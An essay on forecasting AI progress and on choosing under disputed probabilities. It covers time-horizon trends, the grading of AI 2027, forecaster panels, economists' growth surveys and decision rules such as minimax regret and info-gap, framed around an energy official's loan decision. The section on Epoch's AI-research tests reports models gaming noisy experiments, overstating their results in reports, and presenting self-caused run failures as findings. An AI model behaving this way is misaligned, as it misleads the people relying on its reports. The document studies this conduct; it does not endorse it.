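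The order would change for a different question. The energy official needs to know whether customers will still want electricity in 2035, so revenue and signed contracts may be more useful than a perfect measurement of algorithmic progress.

### The scaling wall and GPT-5

In late 2024, many people began to say that AI had hit a "scaling wall". Some meant that training ever larger models on more data was bringing smaller gains. Others meant that AI progress as a whole was about to stall.

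The argument resumed in August 2025 with GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 25% longer than the previous best, set a month earlier. A time horizon that doubles every seven months should rise by about 10% in a month, so the gain was above trend, even though it looked small for such a heavily anticipated model.

A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The result was good evidence against that curve, but it provided little evidence about whether progress might speed up later.

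*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the result with an expectation from an earlier post. If progress in 2025 had been very fast, the 50% time horizon might already have reached eight hours. It was still far below that, but the doubling time had shortened to around 135 days, from 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The 2025 rate amounts to growth of about 6.5-fold a year, which would pass the test in the worked example, while the 2024 rate amounts to 3.9-fold, which would just fail it.

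The same measurements therefore counted against both a general stall and a dramatic acceleration. The narrower claim about scaling held up better, since ryan_greenblatt noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. But capability did not plateau when one method hit a wall, because companies had found other ways to improve their models, above all reinforcement learning. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the eight-hour mark.

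### Scoring the predictions of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, AI Futures graded the forecasts it had made in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

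The overall figure depended on how AI Futures combined its 15 predictions. Across all 15, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%, but averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. AI Futures preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions were about compute, and it didn't want compute to count for almost half the score. For time horizons, the choice of comparison mattered even more. Progress was almost exactly on pace with a typical fast run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace shown on a graph it had shared, which contained an error.

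The biggest shortfall was in how much AI sped up AI research, which matters most to the story. The blog Second Thoughts highlighted the score of only 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied in the comments that the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had thought AI was making research 13% faster in early 2025 and predicted 25% by the end of the year, but later decided that the true figures were 4% at the start and 15% at the end. AI would have gained 2 of the predicted 12 points, or 17%, measured from the original starting point, but 11 points measured from the corrected one.

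That defence is reasonable, but the lower level still matters because a loop that starts weaker needs longer to become self-sustaining, even if it strengthens at the expected rate. Direct evidence about the level was also poor. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers had taken longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's staff later reported that AI doubled their coding speed.

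By November, METR had estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *AI 2027* had depicted AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and Mowshowitz read METR's estimate as several months ahead of that scenario. However, METR estimated how fast models improved, not how fast researchers worked. Still, anyone who had treated the 17% as a measured rate of progress would have had little reason to expect METR's result. The group's overall score had also risen, to between 70% and 90% by the middle of the year.

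Grading a scenario shows how far it was from the truth, but choosing between scenarios also requires knowing what the others predicted. *AI 2027* placed its sharp acceleration in 2027, so much of what it predicted for 2025 also fits steady continuation. AI Futures expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### The mathematical results of 2026

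AI progress in mathematics was much faster than most forecasters expected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

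Patel adds that AI systems have produced hundreds of important results on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had tried for decades to answer.

These results make a forecast shared by two opposing camps look wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published about a year earlier, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Defenders of the forecast could reply that mathematics is not an experimental science, or that the systems answered questions people had already posed. Either reply would narrow the forecast, and the narrower version needs its own date. It could predict, for example, that AI will not lead a discovery in a laboratory science before 2029.

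The results surprised both camps, so they do less to settle the argument than their fame suggests. They favour the *AI 2027* group somewhat, since its members had agreed to the forecast "only barely". They are also strong evidence against a plateau that began before 2026.

The results also raise the probability of a scenario missing from the official's four stories, in which AI surpasses the best experts wherever a computer can check the answer and improves slowly elsewhere. AI can improve at different speeds even in two fields where answers are easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

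### What mathematics shows about work that is harder to check

Patel argues that AI research has more in common with the mathematics AI does well than most people think. Toby Ord had objected that current systems prove theorems but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want training methods that work and don't need a deep theory of why. On this view, much of the progress comes from persistently combining known ideas. One researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

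*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better training technique. Epoch compared their results with the improvement achieved in a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not help.

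The models' failures show a difference between mathematics and AI research. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and both wrote reports that overstated how useful their methods were. A computer proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, and resubmitting the same proof doesn't help. But a training experiment gives a noisy number, so someone has to check whether a gain is real. AI research therefore seems to fall between mathematics and ordinary office work. Owen and Bye tested only one innovation, though, and they say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

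In October 2026, Epoch also tested six AI models on 11 of its own everyday tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

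The remaining criteria may be the hardest, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. But AI can also reach the threshold suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none met its standard, and Hong notes that even the two models ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores fell short. A high rank on a general index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a whole job.

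The mathematical proofs would be likely whether or not AI skill was about to spread to other fields, so the official can't use them to judge whether it will. Epoch's test is better suited to that question. So far it suggests that AI's skill at messier work lags well behind its skill at mathematics, but two rounds a month apart aren't enough to measure how fast the gap is closing.

### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

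Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides mathematics and METR's report, the essay cites Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It also reports that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The last two figures show how much the companies rely on AI, not how much faster they make discoveries.

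In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is naive to think they could already automate office work. He has mainly changed his view of AI research, which he now thinks AI can automate before it solves those problems. If AI research turns out to be much harder to check than mathematics, most of the case for 2030 fails.

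In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He traces the disagreement to whether better AI can keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of chips and data for long enough to fit ten years of progress into perhaps six months. He considers the present evidence too weak to be confident that it can. Gains at fixed compute would be the most direct evidence.

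Erdil's later date for full automation fits his argument, in an earlier interview with Patel, that the Industrial Revolution involved much more than extra horsepower and that very smart AI will likewise be one part of a larger transformation.

Invented numbers can illustrate how two careful people could come to disagree this much. Suppose Patel raised his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 15% to 60%, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.5. If Erdil accepted the same ratio and ended at 20%, he must have started at about 3%. He more likely started higher and thinks the evidence is weaker, because rapid progress in mathematics and a doubled pace at Anthropic could both occur without an explosion following.

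Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Erdil gave an 80% chance that 2029 would arrive without an explosion. If Kokotajlo's figure was 50% and no explosion comes by then, the likelihood ratio in Erdil's favour will be only 1.6. Some of Erdil's other predictions can be checked sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

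The energy official can't wait for those results either, but the loan is long enough that even the more cautious forecast matters. If construction starts in 2027, Erdil's median date for full automation falls about seven years into the twenty-year repayment.

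## What panels of forecasters have predicted and how they have scored

Patel and Erdil are both well informed, and the energy official has no obvious reason to follow one over the other. Another option is to ask hundreds of people for probabilities, combine their answers and check them once the results are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has done this for AI since 2022. Its panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but it is less clear whether anyone should adjust their next forecast to compensate.

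### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants included experts in one of those fields and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting competitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the first 38 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

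| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

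A single surprise at 21% would prove little, since events given that probability should happen about one time in five. Four surprises in the same direction look more like a bias. Multiplying their likelihood ratios favours the experts over the superforecasters by 65 to 1, but that treats the surprises as independent, and the same generation of language models produced all four. The right figure is probably much closer to the largest single ratio, 3.7 to 1.

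Across the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not generally underrate new technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

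Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend. The official should therefore compare any panel's forecast with a plain extrapolation.

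The tournament's short-run results are also little help in deciding whom to trust about the distant future, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views about catastrophic risks this century. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

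### What the first monthly survey asked

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month for three years. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The first wave described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid scenario 23%,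 leaving about half for the moderate one.

The panelists, however, were predicting shares of a vote rather than the probability of each scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes the question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Vote shares and probabilities can differ, since a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

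The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the difference can be large. In an example with invented numbers, one panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. A second panelist thinks rapid progress is 5% likely, and expects the same 85% if it happens but 22% if it doesn't. The expected share is again about 25%, although the first panelist thinks rapid progress is four times as likely.

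Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, especially when the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted votes with ordinary probabilities, and nobody can separate the two.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design. It can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. titotal suggested asking for both the probability and the vote, which would solve the problem but would make the survey longer.

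Bouchard had another objection, which matters more for the plateau and decline stories. Even the slow scenario requires a good deal of progress, and panelists had no option for a standstill or a fall. Bouchard worried that this would lead them to treat substantial progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If Murphy is right, the 28% includes everything from a collapse to steady but unspectacular improvement, so it can't be used as the probability of a plateau.

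### A mathematics forecast that came true early

The second wave ran from August to September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

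It took little more than a year. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the autumn of 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The experts did fairly well on the usual measure, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. Their score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. But the score doesn't depend on how early the event came. If the experts had thought the yearly chance was constant until 2040, their 60% would have implied only about a 7% chance by November 2026. For people who need time to prepare, it is more useful to ask a panel for probabilities at several dates, including near ones.

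### Time horizons and AGI dates in Wave 8

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of its panel survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

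On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the preview of Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast for December. Another 10% would take it past the experts' median, and another 13% past the superforecasters'.

The experts' forecast was reasonable if they were extrapolating the slower of two well-known trends. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run rate. At the faster rate METR had measured for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached nearly six hours.

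Their longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. If it stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the next doubling would take more than two years. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months. The experts' forecast is closer to a plateau than to steady continuation, though neither group was asked about a plateau here.

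These forecasts may be hard to score because the result could depend on which set of tasks METR uses. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks far longer than those in the original test, according to Newsroom America. METR's previous change of tasks shifted its estimates for some models by more than half.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Answers were on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

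The panel still expected AGI to take decades. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057. The definition is demanding, because the system must outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour.

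### Forecasts of restricted access

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, including a forecast relevant to whether access to AI might decline. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

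On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This fits the decline story, but Anthropic had already released both models, so the suspension did not resolve the survey's question about blocked releases. An official worried about losing access would need to ask forecasters about withdrawals as well.

### What economists expect AI to do

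For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected usable answers about the American economy from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so people with a strong interest in AI may be overrepresented.

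Respondents gave probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario. Economists on average gave the rapid scenario 14% and the moderate one 47%. Yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. Under rapid progress, they expected 3.3% and 3.5% respectively. The staff of AI companies and the policy researchers, combined, expected 3.7% and 5.3%.

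The economists' most common reason was that businesses take a long time to absorb a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument.

Karger and colleagues used the answers to test Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of growth in 2030 into four parts.

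| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% |

Almost all the disagreement among the economists was about what capable AI would do to the economy. The pattern was the same for 2050 and for the other outcomes analysed, such as unemployment. But individual economists' uncertainty was about five times as large as the disagreement between them.

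The 0.3% is small because the economists thought the pace of AI would have little effect on growth, even though they disagreed about the pace. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If two economists gave rapid progress probabilities of 5% and 25%, and both thought it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.2 points. If they instead agreed about AI but expected the economy to grow by 2% and 3.5%, their forecasts would differ by 1.5 points.

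The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. This probably changes little, because the median growth forecasts under the two were 2.0% and 2.6%, and moving 43 percentage points of probability from one to the other shifts expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that respondents may have imagined different capabilities for the same scenario.

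The pace of AI progress matters far more for electricity demand than for national growth, so the energy official can't rely on this result. The same economists expected AI to use 2.3% of American electricity in 2030 if progress is slow, 4.9% if moderate and 7.4% if rapid, compared with about 1% in 2024. The slow scenario still assumes that AI improves, so the 2.3% figure can't be used to estimate demand after a collapse in investment.

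### What a panel's average hides

In Wave 8, the average impact that experts expected from AI rose by a fifth of a level. Among all participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. These opposite movements largely cancelled out in the average.

An average can also describe a future that nobody expects. Suppose three advisers tell the official that AI will use 3% of the country's electricity, and two tell him 12%. The average is 6.6%, and a power station built for that would be too large if the first group is right and too small if the second is. The official needs to see both forecasts and find out why the advisers disagree.

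Some methods of combining forecasts preserve more of this spread than others. Karger and colleagues mainly took the median of everyone's low estimates and the median of everyone's high ones. For economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, this gave a range of 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Pooling the economists' full distributions instead raised the top of the range to 8.4%, because it kept the views of those who expected extraordinary growth.

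Pooled distributions can be too wide even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is because pooling adds the disagreement between forecasters to the uncertainty each one has already expressed. Medians seem better for a single best estimate, and pooled distributions seem better for identifying the outcomes a plan has to handle.

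### When pooling helps

Averaging works by cancelling errors that point in different directions. Suppose that n forecasters each have a typical error of σ, with no overall bias, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Then:

expected squared error of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts has a typical error one-tenth as large as one forecaster's. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the typical error falls only to 71% of one forecaster's, and adding another thousand people barely reduces it. Forecasters who read the same reports and extend the same charts will have correlated errors, so recruiting people who use different methods should help more than recruiting more of the same kind.

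The 2022 results fit this account. Taking the median improved accuracy across the whole set of questions, but it could not correct the AI forecasts because both groups had erred in the same direction.

Including weak forecasters can make a team's forecasts worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. The team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap too small to be statistically significant. The team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points per question below them.

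Pooled forecasts do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. This is a reason for caution about AI forecasts, because the most important questions about AI have few resolved precedents.

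### Whether to correct the next forecast

Earlier panels expected slower AI progress than occurred, so there is a fairly good case for shifting the newest forecast somewhat towards faster progress. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated all four AI results, the Millennium Prize result came far ahead of the 2040 deadline, and Wave 8's forecast for December was nearly out of date before the survey closed.

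However, superforecasters may already have corrected their earlier bias towards caution. In 2022, they were much more sceptical about AI than experts were, but by Wave 8 they expected eight-hour time horizons two years earlier than experts did, and AGI three years earlier. Adjusting their newer forecasts for the caution they showed in 2022 may therefore no longer be justified.

The past errors also mostly concern tests and mathematics, where computers can often check the answers, so they give little reason to raise a forecast of economic growth. At least one forecast overestimated progress. AI Futures found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

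If panels have underestimated AI progress in the past, it seems best to correct their new forecasts partially and revise the correction as results come in. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance that AI will reach some test score by the end of 2027, and an official thinks it 50% likely that the panel still underestimates progress on such questions. If it does, events it rates 20% likely happen 40% of the time, and otherwise they happen 20% of the time. The corrected forecast is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. The official's confidence that the panel underestimates progress then rises from 50% to 67% if AI reaches the score by the deadline, and falls to 43% if it doesn't.

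Nobody has yet scored the economists' forecasts of AI's electricity use in 2030, so the official has no scores to correct them with and would do better to widen the range around them in both directions.

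## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Wider ranges make the energy official's forecasts better reflect the uncertainty, but the official still has to decide whether to guarantee the loan, and colleagues may still disagree about the chance of acceleration when the decision is due. Planners call it deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Several decision rules and planning methods work without agreed probabilities, or with only rough ones.

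### Three options and their losses

Suppose the official has three options. Waiting means refusing the guarantee for now. Preparing means buying the site, getting permits and a grid connection, and guaranteeing a small first unit that the builders can extend. Acting strongly means guaranteeing the whole station. The losses below are invented and cover wasted money and harm from power shortages.

| Option | Loss in a plateau | Loss under steady continuation | Loss under acceleration | Worst loss | Worst regret |
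|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Preparing | 5 | 12 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Acting strongly | 30 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

An action's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best action for the future that occurred. Under acceleration, preparing has a loss of 35 and the best action has a loss of 10, so preparing has a regret of 25.

The **smallest worst loss** rule, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, compares only the worst result of each option. It favours acting strongly, because the loss from doing so can never be more than 30.

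**Smallest worst regret.** The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing regrets instead. This favours preparing, whose worst regret is 25.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's smallest and largest possible losses, and a more optimistic decision-maker puts more weight on the smallest. Acting strongly has the lowest average if the smallest loss gets less than half the weight, preparing does from there up to about 93%, and waiting does only above that.

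**Smallest expected loss.** This rule multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. If acceleration has probability p and the other two futures share the rest equally, the expected losses are:

waiting: 15 + 85p

preparing: 8.5 + 26.5p

acting strongly: 22.5 − 12.5p

Preparing is best when p is below 14/39, or about 36%, and acting strongly is best above that. Two colleagues who put the probability of acceleration at 10% and 30% can therefore agree to prepare.

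The threshold also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. It falls to about 11% if everyone rules out a plateau, and rises to 50% if they rule out steady continuation. If they rule out acceleration, waiting is the best choice once the chance of a plateau exceeds about 78%. But waiting is never the best choice if the chance of acceleration exceeds about 7%, because being unprepared for it would do so much harm.

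### What the rules take for granted

To find the option with the smallest worst loss, the official only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. To compare options by regret or expected loss, the official also has to say how much worse one outcome is than another, for example by scoring a blackout and an idle power station in points.

Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) list several tests that a good rule should pass. One is that the choice should not change because of a bonus that arrives in a particular future whatever the decision. Wald's rule and Hurwicz's rule both fail this test. Suppose acceleration would bring the ministry extra tax revenue worth 20 points under every option. The losses under acceleration become 80, 15 and −10. Preparing now has a worst loss of 15, so Wald's rule ranks it above acting strongly, although the revenue has nothing to do with the power station. Regret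 passes because it only compares options within the same future.

The regret rule fails a different test, which is that a new option should not make the official switch between two old ones. Suppose a consultant proposes a crash programme of several stations, with losses of 60, 40 and 0. The official rejects it because its worst regret is 60. But the programme lowers the best possible loss under acceleration from 10 to 0, which raises the worst regret of preparing to 35, so the official switches from preparing to acting strongly.

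Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such switches as a sign that the decision-maker sees the probabilities as ambiguous. That may describe people well, but the same switches could let a lobbyist change a public decision by proposing an option nobody wants. An official who uses minimax regret should therefore settle the list of serious options before calculating regrets.

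### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who can't name one probability may still be able to name a range. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) develops a rule for this case, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100.

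People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than from urn B would have to think black is less than 50% likely in urn B. By the same reasoning, they would have to think red is less than 50% likely there too, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a set of priors for urn B and judge each bet by the worst of them. Their rule is:

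value of an action = the lowest expected utility it has under any prior in the set

If someone thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, either bet on it is worth $30 in the worst case, compared with $50 for urn A (counting utility in dollars).

They proved that people choose in this way if and only if their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. The most distinctive condition is that a mixture of two equally good actions is never worse than either one. In Ellsberg's example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on is such a mixture, and it gives a 50% chance of winning no matter what urn B contains.

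Suppose the official's colleagues put acceleration at anywhere from 10% to 40%, with the rest split evenly. The highest expected loss is 19.1 for preparing and about 21.3 for acting strongly, so the rule favours preparing. If one more colleague says 50%, the highest expected loss for preparing rises to about 21.8, and the rule favours acting strongly, however many colleagues said 20%. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that the rule gives the most extreme priors too much power.

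### How wrong the forecast could be

In info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, the decision-maker starts from a best guess and sets a requirement that the result must meet. They then choose the option that can tolerate the largest error in that guess and still meet the requirement. Ben-Haim (2012) recommends this method in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* for cases where nobody can put a limit on the possible error. It is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a result that is good enough rather than the best.

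Suppose the official's best guess for acceleration is 20%, again with the rest split evenly, and the ministry can accept an expected loss of up to 22.

- Preparing meets this requirement as long as the true figure is below about 51%, so the guess could be 31 percentage points too low.
- Acting strongly meets it as long as the true figure is above 4%, so the guess could be 16 points too high.
- Waiting fails even if the guess is exactly right.

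Preparing is therefore the most robust option. But if the ministry could accept a loss of 25, acting strongly would meet the requirement at every probability of acceleration, while preparing would fail if that probability were above about 62%. Ben-Haim regards such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs.

Ben-Haim also argues that the most robust option is often the one most likely to succeed. In the simplest case, a familiar technology has a known result and a new one looks better but is uncertain. If the familiar technology meets the requirement, choosing it guarantees success. If it doesn't, it is sure to fail, so switching can't lower the chance of success. The decision-maker can therefore choose the option more likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities for the new technology.

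Moshe Sniedovich, a prominent critic, objects in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that the method is local, because it only explores outwards from the best guess. He also considers it a disguised version of Wald's rule. Ben-Haim replies that a plan deserves confidence far from the best guess if it tolerates very large errors, but not if it tolerates only small ones. The reply is reasonable, but someone still has to judge what counts as a large error. For AI progress, where careful forecasters differ by decades, an error of 31 percentage points may not be large.

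### Testing a plan against many futures

All the rules so far choose from a fixed list of options, but the official may be able to improve the options instead. This is the main idea of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to make better decisions without first making better predictions. It has four main steps:

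1. The people involved agree on goals and possible plans, and analysts build a computer model that connects actions to results.
2. The analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. They revise the plan to deal with the failures and test it again.

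In the loss table, preparing does badly only under acceleration. The official might reduce that loss by reserving turbines in advance. Suppose this changes the losses from 5, 12 and 35 to 8, 13 and 22. The revised plan then has both the smallest worst loss and the smallest worst regret, so the official no longer has to choose between Wald's rule and Savage's. It also has the smallest expected loss if the three futures are equally likely.

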